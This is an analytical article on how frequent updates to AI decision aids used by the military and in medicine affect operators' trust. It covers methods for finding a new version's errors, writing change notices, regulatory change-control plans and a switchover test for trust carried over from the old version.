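An enemy can make an old model less accurate by changing camouflage, tactics or equipment. Hegseth's memo therefore calls for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". Slides published by SERC (2024), a systems engineering research centre, similarly predict that the advantage will go to whichever side improves its software "most rapidly & reliably", but they give reliability equal weight with speed.

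The argument is especially strong for recognition models, which identify objects in images or sonar data. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 is one example of their use in combat. Operators flew quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia and selected the final groups of targets on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could use onboard computer vision to identify and prioritise targets even after losing their radio link.

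The pilot cannot correct a recognition error once the link is lost, and so has to decide before then how far to trust the model. Information about a retrained model's weaknesses is therefore useful only if it arrives before the mission. If the enemy starts painting aircraft differently or covering them, a pilot using an old model could be misled just as badly as one using a new model without knowing its new errors.

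Dependence on a single supplier is another argument for frequent change. Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. The supplier might fall behind its rivals, and the dispute showed that access to a model can end for reasons unrelated to its quality. Having several suppliers also lets users compare answers. When two models disagree, at least one must be wrong or incomplete, so an analyst knows to check. Agreement is less informative because both may make the same mistake.

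Operators who use several aids need a separate mental model of each. Michael said that the AI models have different strengths "depending on the mission", so an operator must learn the weaknesses of each one too. If all eight authorised suppliers released a new model every three months, the Pentagon would have 32 releases a year to deploy, or one about every 11 days. No single operator would use all eight, but one who regularly used three would face a change every month.

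Operators may not learn fast enough to keep up with these changes. An operator who handles 20 cases a day, learns the correct answer to one in ten, and adjusts at the slow rate from the vessel experiments would need between 11 and 12 days to adjust halfway to an aid's new reliability. That is more than a third of the time before the next change. Learning which cases the aid gets wrong would probably take even longer.

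Changes to the surrounding software may speed up too. Pentagon procedures for AI-assisted software development, called "Accelerated Mission Software", took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). If the surrounding software starts giving a model different instructions, operators might see new errors even in months when the model stays the same.

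### Whether evaluation has kept pace

Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon was right to remove many of the barriers to faster adoption, and that it should have done so long ago. But they say it has not built the means to evaluate what it now deploys. They argue that it went from one authorised supplier to eight without a matching increase in test facilities, staff or legal capacity. It also missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its main AI projects.

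They argue that language models need a different approach from the military's older AI, which did one task and stayed fixed. A single test before deployment is not enough for a model that does many tasks and changes often. They report that leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions on HalluLens, a test of how often language models make things up. The test dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the models now in Maven are. The wide range still supports their point that one overall score is a poor guide to performance on a particular task.

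Kane and Chaudhry also criticise NSPM-11 for naming no office responsible for making AI reliable and for providing no money. The first criticism is somewhat overstated, because the memorandum gives named officials deadlines for a risk strategy and standard test methods. The second has more basis, because the planned AI test range is "subject to the availability of appropriations" and testing requires people and equipment.

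They predict that hurried evaluation will be self-defeating, because operators will learn not to trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified and will work around it. At the start of the transition, Kahn feared instead that people would rely too much on the new model. The laboratory evidence is consistent with both views. Operators might soon stop using a replacement that fails conspicuously but keep trusting one that makes a few scattered errors.

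A hypothetical example from naval mine-hunting shows when a model should be updated quickly. A model searches sonar images for mines, and a crew checks some of its results. Together they miss 5% of familiar mines and 60% of a new type that the enemy has begun to lay. Retraining would reduce misses on the new type to 10%, but it would also introduce new errors on familiar mines. A crew that kept its old checking habits would then miss 9% of familiar mines, while a crew that knew where the new errors were could keep that figure at 5%.

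| Share of mines that are the new type | Missed with the old version | Missed after the update, crew not told | Missed after the update, crew trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 7.8% | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 9.5% | 7.5% |

An unexplained update does more good than harm only when the new type makes up more than about 7% of the mines. The trained crew does at least as well as either alternative in every row, but training takes time, and if the navy waits for it, the old version stays in use.

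Suppose the training takes two weeks. When 10% of the mines are the new type, delaying the update until the crew is trained means 1.4 more missed mines per hundred during training. Afterward, the crew misses 3.6 fewer per hundred than a crew that never learns about the new errors, which makes up for the extra misses within a week. When half the mines are the new type, the delay means 23 more missed mines per hundred during training and only 2 fewer afterward, so making up the loss would take 23 weeks. In that case the navy should install the update at once and train the crew while they use it.

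## Telling operators what changed, and testing whether they learned it

The developer has to compare the two versions to find new errors before anyone can train a crew on them. The developer then has to describe the differences in a form that operators can use at work. Finding out whether operators have learned these differences requires a separate test.

### Finding the new errors

For a basic comparison, the developer runs both versions on the same cases, choosing ones that neither was trained on and for which experts know the right answer. The result for the 1,000 night and day images in the first section looks like this.

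| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 860 | 40 |
| Version 1 wrong | 80 | 20 |

An open-source Microsoft tool, offered alongside the work of Bansal and colleagues, compares versions with simple pictures such as Venn diagrams. The 40 images are new errors, and the 80 are fixed ones. These counts are enough to calculate a compatibility score, but operators need to know what the 40 images have in common.

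One way to find out is to fit a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about features that people can recognise. The tree predicts whether version 2 makes a new error on a given case. For example, the first question might be whether an image shows a day scene, and the second whether there is snow on the ground. The tree might then show that version 2 makes new errors on 40 of 100 snowy day images and on none of the others. Researchers call this interpretable model comparison, because the result is a rule that people can read.

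A search through many features will also turn up false patterns. If a developer tests 100 features at the usual 5% level of significance, about five will seem linked to the new errors by chance, even if the errors are scattered at random. The developer can guard against this by looking for patterns in one half of the cases and checking whether they hold in the other.

A tree can use only the features that someone has recorded. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method without this limit. The software converts each image or text into a list of numbers, so that similar items lie close together. It then searches for regions where people's existing habit of using or ignoring the aid lowers their accuracy. A language model describes each region in words, from 15 examples inside it and five outside.

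The first description is often too broad, so the software looks for counterexamples. It picks the case outside the group being described that fits the description best and the case inside the group that fits it worst, then prompts the language model for a new description. In one example, the first description mentioned highways at night in various kinds of weather. After two rounds with counterexamples, including a busy city street, the description specified clear and uncongested highways.

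Mozannar and colleagues designed this for a single version of an aid, but it would suit an update because the search starts from what people already do. A developer could enter operators' habits from version 1 and look for regions where those habits now fail. The search would leave out new errors on images that operators already check.

Language models are harder to compare, partly because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose two versions each answer a question correctly in 90% of attempts. If the developer runs each version once, there is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that the old version will be right and the new one wrong, which would look like a new error. Developers therefore need to run each version several times and compare the success rates.

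Long answers also take people a long time to read, but another language model can do some of the reading. Mozannar and colleagues used their describing procedure to contrast written comments from people with and without training. A developer could use it to contrast two models' answers to the same requests, and might find, for instance, that the newer model tends to leave place names out of its summaries. People should then count how often each model does this on fresh requests, because a language model can suggest a convincing difference that does not exist. It may also overlook an error that it would make itself.

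### When labels are scarce or errors form no pattern

Experts may not have time to label 1,000 cases. The two versions always disagree on a new error, so the developer can run both on unlabelled cases and send experts only the disagreements. If the aid in the example gives yes-or-no answers, the versions disagree on 120 images (40 new errors and 80 fixed cases), and experts can ignore the other 880.

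This does not help with situations that are rare in the sample. If version 2 fails on 40% of images of a certain kind and the sample contains only five of them, it has an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of getting all five right. If the sample contains none, the developer learns nothing about them. A change notice should therefore mention important conditions that nobody tested.

Even with plenty of labels, software may miss a real pattern in an aid's new errors, so a developer who finds no pattern can't safely conclude that there is none. Mozannar and colleagues simulated aids and people whose strengths followed known categories, such as an aid that was good at daytime images and bad at highways. They measured how well their method recovered those categories, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. It scored 0.02 on road images, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.17 on exam questions. The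 three rival methods mostly did worse.

If the errors are scattered, a notice can give operators only the error rate. It may then be worth keeping version 1 running in the background. In the example, operators could check all 100 night images, as before, and the 40 day images on which the versions disagree. Those 140 checks would catch every error. Without version 1, operators would have to check all 1,000 images to do the same. This works so well only because version 1 makes no errors by day, and operators cannot use the method if the old supplier has withdrawn its model.

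### Does knowing where an aid fails help people?

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) report in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* that short warnings can help. They recruited 225 online workers to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had a simulated AI aid, and 25 had the aid plus descriptions of its weaknesses. Each person judged 30 cases. The aid was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only 40% of one special group of five cases and 20% of a second group of five. The descriptions appeared beside cases in these two groups and gave the aid's accuracy for that type of case or named the two categories it often confused.

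On the reviews and the birds, people who had the aid and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone (95% confidence intervals of 6 to 22 and 0 to 16 percentage points, respectively). The two groups did not clearly differ on satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. The descriptions did not clearly improve overall accuracy on any task compared with the aid alone, though with 25 people per group the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

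The most relevant result involves two woodpecker species that the aid often confused. People with the aid but no descriptions did worse on these birds than people with no aid, so they were accepting mistakes that many of them could have caught. The descriptions removed this disadvantage. After an update, operators may similarly be able to see a new error but no longer be looking for it.

In the fake-review task, the warnings did not clearly improve results on the cases they covered. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to override the aid. A review is either real or fake, so reversing the answers of an aid that is right 20% of the time would give 80% accuracy. Few people seem to have worked this out, which is a reason for a notice to state what to do as well as how accurate the aid is.

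People who saw descriptions also appeared to rely more on the aid in cases that had no description, although the difference from people who had only the aid was not statistically clear. This extra reliance did no harm in the experiment because the aid was right in 95% of those cases. After an update, however, an incomplete list of weaknesses could make operators more willing to accept errors that the list omits. The descriptions had no clear effect on stated trust.

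Mozannar and colleagues went further and gave people practice. Participants judged whether blurred road images contained a traffic light, with about 50 people in each group and 20 images per person. In each lesson, participants tried an example from one region and learned whether they and the aid had been right. They then read a description of the region and advice on whether to use the aid there, and could look through more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. A similar experiment used multiple-choice exam questions.

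| Group | Accuracy, traffic lights | Accuracy, exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Aid, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Full lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Practice and feedback, no descriptions | 80.4% | Not tested |
| Advice on screen for each case, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Full lessons and advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Only the full lessons on traffic lights produced a statistically clear improvement over no lessons. They also cut the average time per image from 7.8 to 5.9 seconds. The written descriptions may have added little, because the full lessons beat practice and feedback alone by only 2.2 points, a gap that chance could easily explain.

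Every participant, including those without lessons, first saw a card listing the aid's accuracy on several kinds of image, so the experiment roughly compares a written list with a list followed by practice. Part of the card was of little use, however. It reported 62% accuracy for images with one to four traffic lights, which participants could apply only if they already knew whether the image contained a traffic light. A notice should describe new errors by features that operators can recognise before they know the answer.

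The lessons did not help with exam questions. The aid answered 73% of them correctly and people working alone answered 53%, so many participants probably could not have corrected an error even if they had suspected one. Mozannar and colleagues add that the aid's explanations often indicated uncertainty.

Another approach is to show operators the aid's reasoning for each case. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people used an aid to choose between two uninhabited vehicles on each of 120 missions. The aid was 65% reliable for some people and 90% reliable for others. Some saw only its final scores for each vehicle, while others also saw how it had calculated them.

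The fuller display helped people accept good advice from the less reliable aid and judge whether its information was accurate, but it did not eliminate misplaced trust. Among people with the fuller display, those using the 65% reliable aid rejected 76% of its wrong plans, while those using the 90% reliable aid rejected only 65%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examine the reasoning less closely when an aid is usually right. An updated aid that makes a few new errors is still usually right, so operators may ignore the display that would reveal those errors.

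None of these experiments changed the aid partway through, so they are evidence about how people learn an aid's weaknesses, but not about how well people unlearn habits from an earlier version.

### A notice for the image aid

Suppose that 100 of the 900 day images in the example show snow, and that all 40 new errors are on those 100 images. A notice to operators could read as follows.

1. Version 2 of the image aid replaces version 1 at 06:00 today.
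2. START checking day images with snow on the ground. Version 2 gets 40 in 100 wrong. Version 1 got none wrong.
3. KEEP checking night images. Version 2 gets 20 in 100 wrong, down from 100 in 100.
4. On other day images, testers found no errors in 800. They did not test images taken in fog.
5. Practise on the sample images before your next shift, and report any wrong label that this notice does not cover.

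The notice follows the rules that Cabrera and colleagues propose for descriptions of an aid. It tells operators what to do, is easy to remember, and covers only behaviour that is common or has serious consequences. Line 4 gives the number of images tested because, even with no errors in 800, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.4%. Line 5 matters because operators see far more images than testers do, and a supervisor can combine their reports to find a pattern that no single operator would notice.

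The table compares this notice with other ways of preparing operators, assuming that a check always reveals the right label.

| Preparation | Images checked | Errors left, new errors all on snow | Errors left, new errors scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare notice, operator keeps old habits | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Bare notice, operator stops checking | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| List of weaknesses, operator overlooks a quarter of snow scenes | 175 | 10 | No list possible |
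| List and practice, operator spots every snow scene | 200 | 0 | No list possible |
| Forced checking of every image | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

A bare notice takes almost no effort, but it can raise trust without helping operators see where to look. A list takes little effort and could remove most of the new errors if operators remember it and recognise the scenes. Practice should improve both memory and recognition, as long as it includes snow scenes that the aid labels correctly. Otherwise, operators might learn to reverse every label on snow, which would leave them with 60 errors instead of 40 if there are only two possible labels.

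Forced checking is the only option in the table that works against scattered errors. But at thirty seconds an image, it takes more than eight hours per 1,000 images, compared with 1 hour and 40 minutes for the 200 checks on the list. So it makes most sense in the first few days, when nobody is sure the list is complete, or on a random sample. An operator who checks 66 randomly chosen day images has a 95% chance of finding at least one new error.

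Software that forces a check would probably work better if it asked operators for their own answer before showing the aid's, instead of asking them to confirm that they have checked. In Gegoff and colleagues' study, participants had to state on every mission whether the aid's information was accurate, but those with the 90% aid still failed to reject about a third of its wrong plans.

### Too many notices, and secret ones

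Cabrera and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which people who see messages continuously begin to ignore them, and operators who receive a notice every month may likewise stop reading them. Constant on-screen advice is not an obvious solution either, since it did not clearly help Mozannar and colleagues' participants and may have made them worse at exam questions.

One solution is to maintain a single list of what operators should check now, with the latest changes marked. After twelve updates, an operator would have one current list instead of twelve notices, some of them out of date. The developer can keep the list short by leaving out errors that operators would catch anyway and ranking the rest by frequency and harm. A fault that affects two images in 1,000 may belong above the snow problem if it makes ambulances look like military trucks.

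An enemy could also use a list of the aid's weaknesses, for example by moving vehicles across snow on purpose. That is a good reason to keep the list on the same protected system as the aid, but not to withhold it from operators. If some operators lack the clearance to see test results, a commander could order them to check snow scenes without telling them the error rates or the reason. Such an order would reveal less if leaked, though operators may take an unexplained rule less seriously.

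Hawley quotes two unclassified recommendations from the Defense Science Board's otherwise classified report on Patriot. One called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", which would require crews to cope with errors nobody had warned them about.

### What medical regulators want users to know

Medicine has a formal system for planning updates. In the United States, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a medical device generally has to submit it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For an AI-enabled device, the manufacturer can choose to prepare a predetermined change control plan, which allows the FDA to authorise specific changes before the manufacturer makes them. The plan describes the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If a later update follows the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can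 release it without another submission.

Users should hear about the plan as well as the changes, according to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers. The FDA recommends that a device's labelling, which includes its instructions, say that the device has an authorised plan. After each change, the labelling should describe:

- what the manufacturer changed and how
- the device's current performance
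- the data and other evidence behind the change
- how users will learn about changes, for example through a version history

Most of this is advice. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that "should" in its guidance means something is recommended but not required. However, the FDA can require labelling that users need to operate a changing device safely. The current version of the guidance is from August 2025.

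The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has since added advice on timing and training. Its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) suggests a simple release note for a change that barely affects users' work and an advance warning for a major one. Plans should also cover training where users need it. Labelling should match the version the user has and leave out changes the manufacturer has not yet made. This would help prevent a doctor from relying on an improvement before it arrives. The document creates no legal requirements of its own.

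The forum also discusses changes that adapt a device to one hospital or even one patient. Doctors who work at two hospitals could then use different versions of the same device in one week, and each version would need its own notice.

These systems are more thorough than a notice alone, but they could still miss new errors. In an example from the FDA webinar, a manufacturer is allowed to retrain software to find possible cancers faster, as long as its accuracy stays at or above set levels. Two versions that each find 90 of 100 cancers meet the same standard, even if the second misses ten that the first found. A summary of current performance would not reveal these new misses unless it broke the results down by type of case.

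Another weakness is that both the FDA and the forum recommend comparing each change with the device as it was before any changes under the plan, whereas users know the most recent version. Suppose a device read 80% of a certain kind of scan correctly when it was first authorised, 97% after two updates and 88% after a third. The third update looks like an improvement on the original, but doctors would see four times as many errors on these scans as before. Manufacturers should therefore also compare each version with the one it replaces.

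The forum recommends training as needed but does not recommend testing whether users have learned what changed. Patriot's history suggests that such testing matters. Hawley allows that someone may have told users about the system's classification problems, but says that if so, "little effective responsive action was taken."

### A switchover test

In a switchover test, operators who have moved from version 1 and operators trained only on version 2 both use version 2 on the same cases. The software records which labels they check and which they accept, and the records give two main measures:

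carryover of trust = share of new errors accepted by moved operators − share accepted by operators trained only on version 2

carryover of distrust = share of fixed cases checked by moved operators − share checked by operators trained only on version 2

Here are some hypothetical results for the image aid.

| | Moved from version 1 | Trained only on version 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted on new errors | 55% | 30% | 25 points |
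| Correct labels checked on fixed cases | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

The subtraction matters because all operators make some mistakes and some of their checks turn out to be unnecessary. Version 2 still gets a fifth of night images wrong, so even an operator with no old habits has good reason to check them. Only the extra 30 points suggest habits left over from version 1.

Ordinary cases contain too few new errors for this test. At a rate of 4%, 200 cases contain about eight, so each one shifts an operator's result by 12.5 percentage points. Testers could instead use 40 new errors, 40 errors that the new version fixed, and 160 images that both versions label correctly. At 15 seconds an image, the test would take an hour. The developer would need to run both versions on about 1,000 images to collect 40 new errors. It would need more images if operators also practise on new errors, because the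 test should use images they have not seen.

Adding errors to the test makes the aid look worse than it is. Version 2 is right on 94% of images in service but only 83% of the images in this test, so operators might become suspicious and check more. Testers can limit this by withholding the correct answers until the end, and can look for it by comparing early cases with later ones. Giving both groups the same images in the same order keeps the comparison between them fair, although each group's acceptance rate may be lower than in normal work.

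Finding comparable groups is harder. Operators who move from version 1 may have years of experience, while those trained only on version 2 may be new to the job. If the experienced group is better at spotting errors in general, this could hide their misplaced trust. Testers can best solve this by randomly assigning new recruits to start on version 1 or version 2, giving both groups the same amount of practice, and then moving the first group to version 2. This isolates the effect of the switch, but recruits will have weaker habits than long-serving operators. Testers who need to study experienced crews can at least measure how well each person labels images without the aid and adjust for it.

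The number of operators limits how small an effect the test can detect. If individual acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a test with 20 operators in each group measures the difference between the groups to within about 12 points. That is enough to detect the 25-point difference in the table, but not a 10-point one. Halving the margin takes four times as many operators, which small military specialties may not have.

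The same design can compare ways of preparing operators. Testers could assign people moving from version 1 to receive no notice, a notice that says only that the aid has changed, a list of weaknesses, or the list plus practice. The test should include some new errors of a kind the list doesn't mention. If operators with the list accept more of those errors than operators with no notice, the list has made them too confident about whatever it leaves out.

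Commanders also need a limit on the acceptance rate itself. If both groups accept 55% of wrong labels, the difference between them is zero and old habits are not the cause, but the operators are still missing more than half of the new errors.
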